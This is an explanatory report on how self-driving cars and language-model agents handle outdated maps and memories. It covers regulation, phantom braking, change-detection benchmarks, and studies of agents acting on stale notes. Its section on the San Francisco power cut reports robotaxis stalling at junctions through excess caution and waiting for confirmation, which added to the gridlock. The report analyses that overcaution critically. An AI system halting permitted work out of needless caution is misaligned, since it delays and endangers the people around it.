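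The regulation treats both errors as safety problems. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards from "false/missed detection" in a system that has no fault. The international standard ISO 21448 also deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules, the California DMV acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, and it asks manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they used.

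An EU-approved car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the limit of its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to work. If the manufacturer makes a correct map one of these conditions, its cars must stop whenever they find the map wrong. Otherwise, they may slow down and continue.

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to give the protection of human life the highest priority and also to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. Taken literally, the first requirement would set the threshold at zero, and no car could move. But a footnote suggests that regulators could accept a rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation when driverless vehicles enter the market, so the regulation does allow some risk in exchange for transport.

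The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) comes closer to addressing the map problem, but only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Such a car need not stop because a positioning error makes it appear to have left its permitted area, and it may continue at once if a later check confirms that it is still inside. The amendment also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the parking area, which would include a new layout, and requires designers to avoid any negative effect on traffic flow. It leaves the 2022 performance requirements for ordinary driverless vehicles unchanged.

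The United Nations has drafted wider rules for systems that drive without constant human supervision. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), such a system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show this through a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than by passing a fixed set of tests. How a company handles outdated maps would form part of that argument. A careful driver who finds that a familiar road looks different slows down and looks again, much as the threshold rule recommends.

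These rules are not yet in force as a binding UN regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

California's rules also let emergency officials send a message marking an "avoidance area", which the manufacturer must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid for as long as the officials specify. A car could therefore have to turn back because of a fire it can't detect, even if its map is correct and it has a clear view of an empty street.

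### Needless braking

The main objection to the cautious rule is that acting on a false report of danger can also hurt people. *Phantom braking*, in which a car brakes sharply for something that isn't there, puts people in the vehicles behind it at risk. The American road-safety regulator began investigating the problem in February 2022 after complaints from Tesla owners.

Suppose two cars are travelling 50 metres apart on a motorway at 120 km/h. The one in front brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of its tyres. If the driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars still collide at a relative speed of about 70 km/h. Had the front car braked at 4 metres per second squared, the driver behind, reacting and braking as before, would have stayed at least 25 metres clear.

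Hard braking in front of other traffic therefore has a much larger $F$ than a gentle slowdown. After a first alarm with a 0.5% chance of being right, about 190 hard stops out of 191 would be needless. If more than one in 190 of those caused a crash as bad as the one the remaining stop prevents, braking hard at every first alarm would do more harm than good. If the designer counts harm to the driver behind in $F$, then under the rule, the car should slow down early and gently, and brake hard only when the evidence is strong or the road behind is empty.

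In a car with driver assistance, the driver can sometimes cut a false alarm short by pressing the accelerator. The United Nations rules for such systems hold the driver responsible for controlling the car at all times. A robotaxi has no driver, so its software has to take the traffic behind it into account by itself.

Regulators have tended to count missed hazards more carefully than false alarms. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024) observe in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* that international rules on automated driving focus on safety and address traffic efficiency only marginally, although their restrictions inevitably affect traffic flow. The UN draft does contain a clause against unreasonable disruption, and Britain proposed guidance on it in April 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal allows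 normal interactions, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn, even when other road users have to adjust their speed.

A harder problem is that stopping can itself be dangerous. In the same month, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out that the UN text would not require manufacturers to report a car that completed its fallback but stopped in an unsafe place. Without those reports, regulators would know far more about the harm from too little caution than about the harm from too much. The EU's 2022 regulation is better on this point because it requires the car to record the time and position of each minimal risk manoeuvre and each request to a remote operator. Those records would at least show where cars keep stopping for no good reason.

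### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stalled. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

When a self-driving car's map shows a working traffic light but its cameras detect no light, the power may have failed, a truck may be blocking the view, or the software may have missed a light that is still on. Driving through an undetected red light could be fatal, so the car should use some caution.

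Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes also request a "confirmation check" before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. In the larger power cut it describes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

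The company attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead signals, which is plausible, since the police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. Its account doesn't say how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so it's unclear how much the robotaxis contributed. The bottleneck was the extra precaution, and the 7,000 crossings show that recognising a dark signal was not the main difficulty.

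Queues of this kind grow quickly. Suppose ten remote staff each handle one request a minute, and requests normally come in at three a minute. Almost every car gets an answer straight away. If a power cut raises the rate to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. Each stationary car may also block others, which then need help too. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

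Always stopping when in doubt fails as a policy for a fleet, even if it looks reasonable for each car. Ordinary camera errors occur at different times and places, so one person can help many stopped cars in turn. Under this policy, a power cut stops every car in the area at once, and they all need help at the same time. An error in a shared map could do the same, for example if an update wrongly marked a whole district as closed.

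The threshold rule can deal with this if $F$ includes the delay to everyone the stop holds up. Suppose a needless slowdown delays one vehicle by five seconds, and a missed hazard is still as bad as 1,000 such slowdowns. If a car stops on an empty street and gets an answer in ten seconds, the stop counts as 2 slowdowns, and the threshold for it is 0.2%. If the same stop during the power cut lasts ten minutes and holds up 20 other vehicles, it counts as 2,520 slowdowns, which is worse than the missed hazard, and the threshold rises to 72%. These figures still leave out the chance of blocking an ambulance.

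In both situations, the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop even if the threshold for waiting is high, because stopping takes only a few seconds and removes most of the danger. The calculation rules out only a further, long wait for confirmation.

A single dark signal might be a camera fault, but if dozens of cars encounter dark signals in the same district within minutes, a power cut is by far the most likely explanation. Waymo has begun to apply this reasoning by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively". It is also revising the confirmation checks to suit the size of its current fleet.

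No single car can calculate the full delay that stopping would cause, because that depends on how many others are already waiting. The operator knows how many are waiting, and could send every car the current waiting time along with the news of the power cut. The software could then raise the threshold for asking as the queue grows. A car that still needs an answer should pull in to the kerb before it asks, since it delays far fewer people there than in the middle of a junction.

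## Whether a vehicle can tell that its map is out of date

The alarm example used invented figures for its detector, which caught 95% of changes and raised a false alarm at 1% of unchanged places. Two of the four views depend on how close real detectors come to those figures. A car that weighs its map against its sensors needs alarms to be much more common at changed places than at unchanged ones, since otherwise an alarm barely alters the odds that the map is wrong. An operator that relies on its map needs ordinary vehicles to find changes cheaply. The cautious rule can work with a less accurate detector, and mapless driving hardly needs one, since the car acts on what its cameras show whether or not it matches a map.

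### Why detectors learn from altered maps

Change detection compares sensor data with the stored map to determine whether the map is out of date, either for the whole scene or for each element in it. The task is difficult even for people, because a city scene can contain dozens of lanes, crossings and other features. Lambert and Hays note that real changes tend to be small, such as one repainted lane in a scene that otherwise matches the map. A detector has to pick out that lane and ignore differences in season, lighting, paint wear and parked vehicles.

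A neural network would normally learn to recognize an outdated map from thousands of examples, but very few exist. Nobody knows in advance where a city will repaint a street, so a company has to search for changes in recordings of ordinary driving. Researchers therefore make their own examples. Faking camera images of a rebuilt street is hard, but software can easily edit a map, which is a list of lines and shapes. Deleting a crossing from a correct map produces something like a map made before the city painted that crossing. A model trained on these artificial changes may perform worse on real ones, a problem called the *sim-to-real gap*.

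### The Trust but Verify dataset

Lambert and Hays built the first public dataset of real map changes, also called Trust but Verify, partly to measure this gap. They searched thousands of hours of fleet recordings, and three separate panels of reviewers identified, confirmed and described the changes. The dataset has 1,043 drives, which last 54 seconds on average. The researchers used the 799 drives with a correct map for training and saved over 200 of the rest, which contain real changes, for evaluation. About 83% of the changed frames show only a new lane layout. The others involve an added or removed crossing.

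For training, software made six kinds of edit to the correct maps. It inserted or deleted crossings, deleted lane lines, changed their colour or pattern, and added cycle lanes. Hand-written rules kept each edit consistent with the road's layout.

The researchers drew the map as an image from the camera's viewpoint, then compared two ways of combining it with the camera image. An *early-fusion* network stacks the two images like extra colour channels, so it can compare a painted line with the mapped line at the same spot from its first layer onwards. A *late-fusion* network condenses each image separately and compares only the results, after much of the detail about position has been lost. The best early-fusion network also received another network's labels for which pixels were road, lane markings or crossings.

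Each score below is a mean accuracy, the average of the share of changed frames that a detector flags and the share of unchanged frames that it does not flag. Guessing therefore scores 50%. The last two columns give these two shares for real changes.

| Detector | Artificial changes | Real changes | Changed frames flagged | Unchanged frames passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, front camera | 84.2% | 72.3% | 67% | 78% |
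| Late fusion, front camera | 81.1% | 49.6% | 13% | 86% |
| Map alone, front-camera view | 84.4% | 54.3% | 38% | 71% |
| Early fusion, view from above | 91.3% | 67.3% | 58% | 77% |

Late fusion scored only three points below early fusion on artificial changes, but did no better than chance on real ones. The extra labels don't explain the difference, because early fusion still reached 68.2% without them. The view from above scored highest on artificial changes but 24 points lower on real ones. It scored about the same as the front camera's view when the count included every change within 20 metres, even those the front camera couldn't see.

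The third row is the most worrying. This network had no camera images, so it could not compare the map with the street, yet it scored as well on artificial changes as the best front-camera detector. It had learned to recognise edited maps from clues such as asymmetrical crossings and unlikely paint patterns. A detector with camera images can learn to rely on the same clues, so a high score on artificial changes is weak evidence that it compares the map with the street at all.

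The detector that scored 72.3% is less useful than that score suggests. An alarm from it multiplies the odds of a change by 67/22, or about 3, compared with 95 for the invented detector. On a map that a fleet keeps current, one alarm raises the chance of a change from 0.0055% to about 0.017%, which is well below even the cautious rule's example threshold of 0.1%. It would take nine independent alarms to pass 50% on that map, or five on the five-month-old map of Pittsburgh.

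Lambert and Hays concluded that their models were far from accurate enough for use in a car. Randomly withholding the map or the labels during training raised the best score only slightly, to 73.4%. The best network was fast enough, taking about two milliseconds per image plus the time to produce the labels.

These results date from 2021, but a later system, RTMap, was not much better on the same data. Du and colleagues describe RTMap as highly sensitive to changes, but when they tested it on the dataset's added and removed crossings, it flagged 48.9% of the changed cases and passed 66.0% of the unchanged ones. The mean of the two was 57.4%, compared with 54.1% for the older detector.

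### Three years of real changes

Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, had a much larger supply of real changes. Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, compared the company's 2020 and 2023 maps and selected 1,240 half-minute recordings from the places that differed. They counted only changes large enough that the company had recorded the area again. Their models received the 2020 map with camera and lidar data from 2023 and had to output the 2023 map.

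This is prior-informed mapping, as in MapEX, so the model has no separate output for whether the old map is out of date. It has detected a change if its output correctly differs from that map. The researchers trained their models on more than 13,700 scenes from Houston and Mountain View with artificial errors in the maps, and kept the test areas out of training. The scores are mean average precision (mAP). The "mixed" errors in the second row were small errors of every kind except smooth warping, and each row below it adds or strengthens one kind.

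| Errors in the training maps | Artificial errors | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 82.4 |
| Mixed, small | 99.3 | 85.7 |
| Whole map shifted (0.5 m) and rotated (0.5°) | 99.4 | 86.5 |
| Single points moved (0.5 m) | 99.3 | 86.4 |
| Map smoothly warped (1 m) | 97.1 | 86.2 |
| Whole elements moved (0.5 m) | 97.9 | 86.1 |
| Half of the elements duplicated | 99.2 | 86.0 |
| 80% of the elements removed | 60.1 | 60.7 |

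The model trained on small mixed errors scored 13.6 points lower on real changes than on artificial errors. The model in the first row, trained only on perfect maps, had learned to copy them. Copying a three-year-old map scored 82.4 because most of each scene had stayed the same. The best model scored about four points higher, which is less than a quarter of the 17.6 points it could have gained over copying.

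Shifting and rotating the whole map helped most, as Bateman and colleagues had good reason to expect. A model may be able to smooth out jitter in single points without using its sensors, but it needs them to correct a shift of the whole map. Still, the advantage over the small mixed errors was less than one point, and some of that may be chance. Removing many elements made performance clearly worse, though one might expect it to teach the model to rely on its sensors.

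In the researchers' examples, the model correctly redrew an altered driveway and a new kerb, but its output stayed close to the old map when a junction had gained extra medians or a new road had been built. This is the opposite of what safety requires, because the model falls back on the old map where that map is most misleading.

The mirrored maps that Peng and colleagues tried may be a poor stand-in for outdated ones. A mirrored map conflicts with the street almost everywhere, which may make it easier to reject than a map that lacks one new median but is right about nearly everything else.

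### How copying earns a high score

Suppose a test contains 1,000 map elements, 50 of which have changed. One model copies the old map. Another uses sensor data and correctly updates 35 of the 50 changed elements, but it also introduces errors into 38 elements that were right.

| | Copies the map | Repairs the map |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged elements correct | 950 of 950 (100%) | 912 of 950 (96%) |
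| Changed elements correct | 0 of 50 (0%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All elements correct | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Average of the two separate scores | 50% | 83% |

By the overall score, the model that detects nothing is slightly better. If a share $q$ of the elements has changed, and a model gets a share $u$ of the unchanged and $c$ of the changed elements right, its overall score is

$$(1-q)\,u+q\,c$$

Copying gives $u=1$ and $c=0$, so it scores $1-q$. Another model does better only if $qc>(1-q)(1-u)$, which means it must correct more elements than it makes wrong. This becomes harder as changes become rarer.

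For SceneEdited, Lin and colleagues made more than 23,000 artificial changes to objects such as utility poles, buildings and overpasses in three-dimensional maps. About 2 million cells changed, compared with 870 million in the correct maps, so a program that left the old maps alone would get more than 99% of the cells right. They therefore score only a program's additions and removals, by comparing them with the correct ones.

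Averaging a detector's accuracy on changed places with its accuracy on unchanged places gives the two equal weight, but on a well-kept map, unchanged places outnumber changed ones by about 18,000 to one. A detector with a mean accuracy of 72.3% can therefore raise alarms that are nearly all false. Judging a detector requires both scores and the rate at which streets change.

### Changes edited by hand

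Trust but Verify has real outdated maps and sensor data that contradict them, but no corrected maps of the changed places, so it can show whether a model notices a change but not whether it updates the map correctly. *ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) added corrected maps for a test set of 111 drives. For training, it replaced scripted edits with realistic ones made by hand on the maps of 697 drives. It set aside another 102 drives, all from Washington, D.C., to measure performance on artificial changes.

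An annotator can describe a change to a street as a set of edits to single lane segments or crossings. An edit can change an element's shape, markings, type or connections, or insert or delete an element. Different edits can produce the same street, which would confuse a network that learns from them. If a city turns a cycle lane into a car lane, for example, an annotator could delete the old lane and insert a new one, or change the existing lane's type, width and markings.

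Wild and colleagues let annotators insert or delete map elements only when the connections between lanes have changed. Otherwise, annotators edit the existing lane, which preserves the link between each old element and its new version. When a road gains a lane and it isn't clear which one is new, annotators begin from the right-hand side in the direction of travel.

The hand-made edits reduced the sim-to-real gap. When the model trained on scripted edits like those of Lambert and Hays, its accuracy at detecting changes was 36.0 points lower on real changes than on artificial ones. When it trained on the hand-edited maps, the difference was 3.5 points.

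A detector can have a small gap between its accuracy on artificial and real changes and still be poor, since random guessing would score about the same on both. On real changes, the model trained on hand-edited maps had a mean accuracy of 64.6% across insertions, deletions, new shapes and new markings. Its accuracy at deciding whether anything in the scene had changed was 71.5%, close to the 72.3% reported in 2021, though the two tests differ. The clearest benefit of a small gap is that developers can use the score on artificial changes to predict performance on real ones.

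The mAP scores for the updated maps separate changed from unchanged elements:

| Elements in the real test maps | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 78.8 |
| Unchanged | 78.5 |
| Changed | 14.0 |
| Deleted | 16.3 |
| Inserted | 7.6 |
| New markings | 6.3 |
| New shape | 4.6 |

A reader could not infer the 14.0 from the overall score. The separate scores are strict, though, because an element counts as correct only if the model gets both its position and its change status right. The model did better on changed crossings (19.0) than on changed lanes (9.0). It scored lowest on new shapes, probably because a slight shift in a kerb is hard to distinguish from the model's usual position errors.

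Wild and colleagues also trained models without change labels, using four kinds of artificially outdated map. The models' overall scores were between 71.5 and 77.7, compared with 39.4 for a model without a map, but they behaved differently. The model trained on hand-made edits could follow complex alterations, while the one trained on scripted edits mostly changed lane markings. Those trained on random errors made only small position corrections. The models with cruder training were steadier where nothing had changed, so there is a trade-off between following changes and leaving correct entries alone.

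### Detection in 2026

AutoNavi's quality scores of over 98% are the highest figures from production systems in 2026, but they do not measure change detection. The software that Ning and colleagues describe takes road or lane lines from earlier processing and keeps their positions fixed, so it cannot move a line that was supplied in its old position.

Several new detectors combine observations to determine whether a map is out of date. *SeqHDMapCDNet*, the network in *Investigation on change detection of high definition HD map* (2026), analyses sequences of data and is intended to speed up map updates and reduce manual checks. Successive frames tend to share errors, so a sequence should help most when the view changes over its course.

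*Online Geometric Change Detection via Scene Decomposition* (2026) applies the idea to laser data. A single scan is too sparse to show small objects reliably, so the system builds small local maps from the new data and compares them with the old map in sections. It then checks whether a different position, field of view or obstruction explains an apparent change. It is designed to find changes such as a fallen tree within a few seconds.

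*FOCUS* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running belief about every mapped object and updates it with each observation, much as a persistence filter does. To calibrate itself without human labels, the system replays the original recording against the finished map. Nothing can have changed between the recording and the map made from it, so any mismatch must be a false alarm. The false-alarm rate measured this way is probably lower than the rate on later visits, when the light and the viewpoint will be different.

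Better test data may matter more than any of these designs. *LoDA* (2026) introduces a public benchmark from laser surveys of the Australian suburb of Subiaco in 2023 and 2025, with labels for the objects that changed between them. Because these changes are real, a detector can't succeed by spotting signs that a map was edited. The benchmark compares two complete surveys, which suits map maintenance. A car has a harder task because it has only a partial view from its current trip.

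### Permanent and temporary changes

A weak detector can still help an operator find permanent changes, because the operator can wait for more passes. For example, the front-camera detector from 2021 flags 67% of changed frames and 22% of unchanged ones. If each drive past a place gives one independent reading, more passes make it easier to tell whether the place has changed.

| Drives past the place | Alarms required | Changed places flagged | Unchanged places flagged |
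|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 80% | 7% |
| 20 | 10 | 97% | 0.5% |

With 20 drives, staff could find nearly all the changes by checking only about one place in 200. On a well-kept map, only about one flagged place in 100 would really have changed, but checking them all may be an acceptable workload for staff looking at images. On the five-month-old map of Pittsburgh, more than half of the flagged places would have changed.

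These figures are optimistic, because real readings are not fully independent. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) lists detection errors, differences between sensors and combining data from larger fleets among the unsolved problems. The wait can also be long, since 20 drives take more than five weeks on a street that gets one fleet visit every two days.

A car that has just reached a changed street can't wait for 19 other cars to drive it. At the accuracy measured so far, a single pass does not justify deleting a lane from the map. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the map is current, since it cuts the odds of a change by only a little more than half.

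The accuracy figures from these road tests don't show how well a car detects temporary changes. Lambert and Hays left such changes out of their dataset, and Wild and colleagues built on that dataset. The Nuro test used differences between two maps three years apart, which would omit almost any closure that began and ended in between. A car might recognise cones well and still miss new lane lines, or the reverse, so developers have to test the two abilities separately.

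An operator that collects alarms also has to find out how long a change lasts before it edits the map. If a crew closes a lane for the day, 20 drives in one afternoon may all produce the same alarm as if the city had permanently removed the lane. The operator can distinguish the two cases only by using data from drives on later days.

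## What agents do when memory and observation disagree

Detecting a change helps only if the agent acts on it. When a self-driving car's map and sensors conflict, its software can apply a fixed rule or a calculated threshold. Many AI agents have no such rule. Their designers put the agent's stored notes and current observation into one prompt and let a language model choose the next action, so the model can act on a wrong note instead of a correct observation.

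### Outdated notes on a grid of ice

Sun and Zhang measured how often this happens in SpatialSTALE, a study that uses the game FrozenLake and 64 fixed notes about its 8-by-8 grid. The player starts in one corner and has 50 moves to reach the opposite corner. About a quarter of the cells are holes at first, and stepping into a hole ends the game.

The grid changed in one of three ways, always leaving a route to the goal. In the mildest setting, five to seven scattered cells flipped before play began. In the clustered setting, up to 16 cells flipped in small neighbourhoods, which left about nine of the 64 notes stale. In the third setting, the grid changed during play. After every fifth move, there was a 70% chance that two cells would flip.

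At each move, a language model received the whole current grid as text, its position, and the goal, then chose a direction. The researchers compared four ways of using memory: giving the model all the notes unchanged, giving it none, having it check the notes once beforehand and remove any that conflicted with the grid, and having it do this check in batches of ten. The batch method, called OMCD, also repeated the check after each change during play. Every combination ran for 250 episodes, five on each of 50 grids.

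The table gives the results for clustered changes. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of episodes that ended in a hole, and the second is the percentage that reached the goal.

| Navigator | All notes | One self-check | Batch filter | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4 / 14.4 | 66.0 / 16.0 | 31.6 / 32.8 | 28.0 / 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 / 40.4 | 34.8 / 48.8 | 31.2 / 49.6 | 30.0 / 53.6 |
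| GLM-5.1 | 21.6 / 74.8 | 10.0 / 83.2 | 10.0 / 83.2 | 1.6 / 83.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0 / 80.0 | 10.0 / 78.0 | 10.0 / 82.0 | 8.0 / 80.0 |

With unchanged notes, GPT-4o died more than twice as often as with no notes and reached the goal half as often. The games in which it died lasted 8.5 moves on average, while its successful games took 14.5, close to the minimum of 14. In one game, an old note marked cell (5,4) as safe, but the current grid listed it as a hole. GPT-4o headed straight there and died on its ninth move. With that note filtered out, it took a detour and reached the goal in 26 moves.

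Without notes, GPT-4o ran out of moves on the same grid. This happened in 43% of its games without notes, judging by the table, but in about 32% according to the paper's appendix. The low death rate may therefore partly reflect slow progress.

The harm was much smaller for some of the other models. Unchanged notes raised Claude's death rate by about 20 percentage points and Qwen's by four. Qwen's increase may be chance. All its rates in the study are multiples of 2%, as if the five episodes on each grid always ended alike. If they did, the increase is from four grids to six. GLM's success rates with no notes, one self-check and the batch filter are identical in all three settings, which is unlikely for separate runs of 250 episodes. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is the oldest of the four models, so the 74.4% figure is a poor guide to newer models.

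Filtering removed most of GPT-4o's extra deaths, but giving the filter perfect knowledge of which notes were stale did not detectably improve results further. The remaining failures therefore seem to come mostly from poor route choice. A simple path-finding program would reach the goal on almost every grid.

Sun and Zhang also point out that whenever GPT-4o died on a changed cell despite the batch filter, the filter had scored above 0.9 in that run. They infer that the filter had already removed the stale note about that cell. This is weaker evidence, because a filter can miss one of nine stale notes and still score above 0.9.

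### The same grid as a picture

The researchers also showed the current grid as a picture, with coloured squares and printed coordinates, and asked six models to judge whether each note was stale. They scored the answers by *F1*, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged notes that really are stale) with recall $R$ (the share of stale notes that the model flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

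When the grids were given as text, all four models in the table averaged above 0.88. With pictures of the same grids, Qwen still scored 0.887, but Claude's score dropped by 0.13, GPT-4o's dropped by 0.60, and GLM's fell to 0.067. Qwen's score shows that the pictures contained the necessary information.

GLM's judgments barely depended on the picture. When a note described a cell as safe, GLM flagged the note as stale 5.0% of the time if the cell was still safe and 4.5% of the time if the cell had become a hole. Claude's rates were 1.4% and 92.5%. GLM also reported complete confidence in all 6,400 of its judgments in the two settings where the grid changed before play, so a filter based on stated confidence would have caught none of the errors. In the three published examples, its explanations agreed with the note and contradicted the picture, and one called a dark hole light blue.

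Sun and Zhang conclude that GLM could recognise the cells but failed to compare the note with the picture. But a model that could not read the picture and just repeated the notes would produce the same pattern. Asking GLM for the colour of a cell without showing it the note would help separate the two explanations.

Claude was better at detecting the more dangerous changes. When changes were clustered, it flagged 94.5% of the 436 stale notes about cells that had become holes, but only 63.6% of the 121 about holes that had frozen over. Missing a new hole can be fatal, while missing new ice leads at most to a detour. This pattern was specific to Claude, since Qwen detected nearly all of both kinds.

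### What a full view of the grid leaves out

The text version always shows the whole grid correctly, so a perfect navigator would gain nothing from the notes, even if none were stale. An imperfect one might benefit from having the grid repeated in other words, which could explain why GPT-4o reached the goal slightly more often with filtered notes than with none. Claude, however, did worse with filtered notes than with none in all three settings. The design can therefore measure the harm from stale notes, but not whether keeping a memory is worthwhile.

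Sun and Zhang found a hint of the benefit in a small test with pictures. They ran 30 episodes in each of three settings, and the table shows the total successes out of 90.

| Navigator | No notes | All notes | Batch filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 82 | 77 | 83 |

The models that were worst at using pictures to spot stale notes gained the most from unchanged notes. If a model can't read the picture, the grid is in effect hidden, and mostly correct notes are better than none. The numbers are small, and the study gives no death rates for this test, so the notes may have led to more deaths as well as more successes.

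A better test would show the agent only the grid cells near the player, so that its notes would be its only information about distant cells. The agent would have to plan with those notes, check each one when the cell came into view, and correct it if necessary. Experimenters could then measure how much accurate notes help and whether that outweighs how much outdated ones hurt performance.

### Robots in homes where objects move

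Two simulator studies from 2026 come close to this test. *SpaMEM* (2026) notes that most simulators keep the layout fixed throughout an episode. In *EvoNav-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot search a simulated home for three to five objects in turn. Between searches, there was a 50% chance that objects in one room would move while the robot was elsewhere. About 38% of the objects it had to find had moved earlier in the episode.

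The researchers built three versions of an agent. The first keeps its stored object locations, the second clears its memory before each search, and the third goes to the stored location and deletes the entry if the object isn't there. The table gives the percentage of successful searches among those that could follow a change.

| Object recognition | Target | Keep | Clear | Check and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
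| Perfect | Not moved | 65.1 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| Perfect | Moved | 54.1 | 60.6 | 68.8 |
| By vision models | Not moved | 50.0 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| By vision models | Moved | 29.4 | 44.0 | 52.3 |

With perfect recognition, keeping old entries added 3.7 points when the target had stayed put and cost 6.5 when it had moved. If a share $m$ of the targets has moved, keeping the entries is better than clearing them when

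$$3.7\,(1-m) > 6.5\,m$$

or when $m$ is below about 36%. With recognition by vision models, the same calculation gives about 4%. The figures are rough, because the tests covered only a few hundred searches, but the difference makes sense. A robot with poor vision also writes poor notes, so its memory contains errors even before anything moves. Sun and Zhang's notes were perfect when written, which is why they could help a model that read the pictures badly.

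Checking and correcting had the highest overall success rate of the three versions with either kind of recognition. It works well in a home because a wrong entry only wastes a trip. But checking is safe only if the agent's sensors can detect a danger before the agent reaches it. On the ice, an agent that tested a note by stepping onto the cell would die if the note was wrong. A car can approach a closed lane slowly and look, but it must not test a flooded underpass by driving in.

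*Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot's searches for small items, such as cans and spoons, in simulated copies of real homes. The robot starts with an empty memory, and about 45% of its targets have moved. The researchers repeated 245 of the searches with parts of the agent removed. The efficiency column shows the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, averaged over successful searches only. It is calculated from the paper's published scores.

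| Agent | Objects found | Efficiency when successful |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier searches | 33.1% | 28% |
| Memory without corrections | 24.9% | 57% |
| Memory with corrections | 36.7% | 58% |

Uncorrected memory lowered the agent's success rate below that of the agent without memory, as it did for GPT-4o on the ice. But here memory also roughly doubled the efficiency of successful searches. A robot that clears its memory to avoid stale entries would lose most of that gain.

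The agent corrects its memory by returning to the exact viewpoint of an earlier picture and comparing the picture with what it sees now. When it returned to the right table or counter but not to the same viewpoint, it found only 29.0% of the objects. Matching the viewpoint removes differences caused by the camera's angle, so any remaining differences are more likely to be real changes.

Both studies leave out difficulties that a physical robot would face. Wang and colleagues' simulator supplies the map of free space, and objects stay in place during a search in both studies. The changes affect objects but not the routes between rooms, so the results provide little evidence about how an agent would handle a closed corridor. Bogenberger and colleagues worked on the problem in real rooms in a 2026 paper that Huang and colleagues cite.

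### Noticing a change without acting on it

Correcting an entry is easy when the robot finds an empty table, but harder when the new information never mentions the old entry, as with the cyclist who reported a broken leg. Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios of this kind for STALE and wrote three queries for each. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second wrongly assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third asks for a plan, such as one for this week's commute, without mentioning either fact.

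The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the new information concerns the same fact as the old, such as where the user lives.

| System | Direct question | Misleading request | Planning request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 |
| CUPMEM | 91 | 78 | 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary language models tested, usually recognised the outdated fact when asked about it, but accepted it in most of the misleading requests. It did worse on all three questions when the change was indirect, as with the broken leg. A navigation agent could fail in the same way by giving a passenger the quickest way to a bridge despite having a recent report that the bridge is closed.

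Retrieval failures explain only part of the problem. LightMem, a memory system that retrieves stored entries for a language model, retrieved the new information for 68% of the planning requests but still gave a wrong answer in 79% of those cases. The trouble began earlier, when LightMem stored the new information. At that point it recalled the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

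Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMEM, therefore settles conflicts before anyone asks a question. When new information arrives, it searches for old entries that the change might affect, including entries on other subjects, and marks them as current, outdated or unresolved. With the same language model (GPT-4o mini), this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMEM got 91% of the direct questions in the table right but only 32% of the planning requests, so even explicitly recording that a fact was outdated did not ensure a suitable plan.

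### Revoking a memory

Deleting an entry at the first contradiction is risky if the new observation might be wrong. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, propose a more gradual method. Each memory has a subject and a claim, such as "north bridge" and "open". Evidence for the claim adds to a count $s$, and evidence against it adds to a count $f$. The estimated chance that the claim is still valid is

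$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA revokes the memory if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow to drop a well-established memory, because after ten confirmations it would take 25 contradictions to bring $q$ below 0.3. A second rule therefore revokes a memory when it has at least three recent outcomes and less than 34% of them were successes, so two failures in three can be enough.

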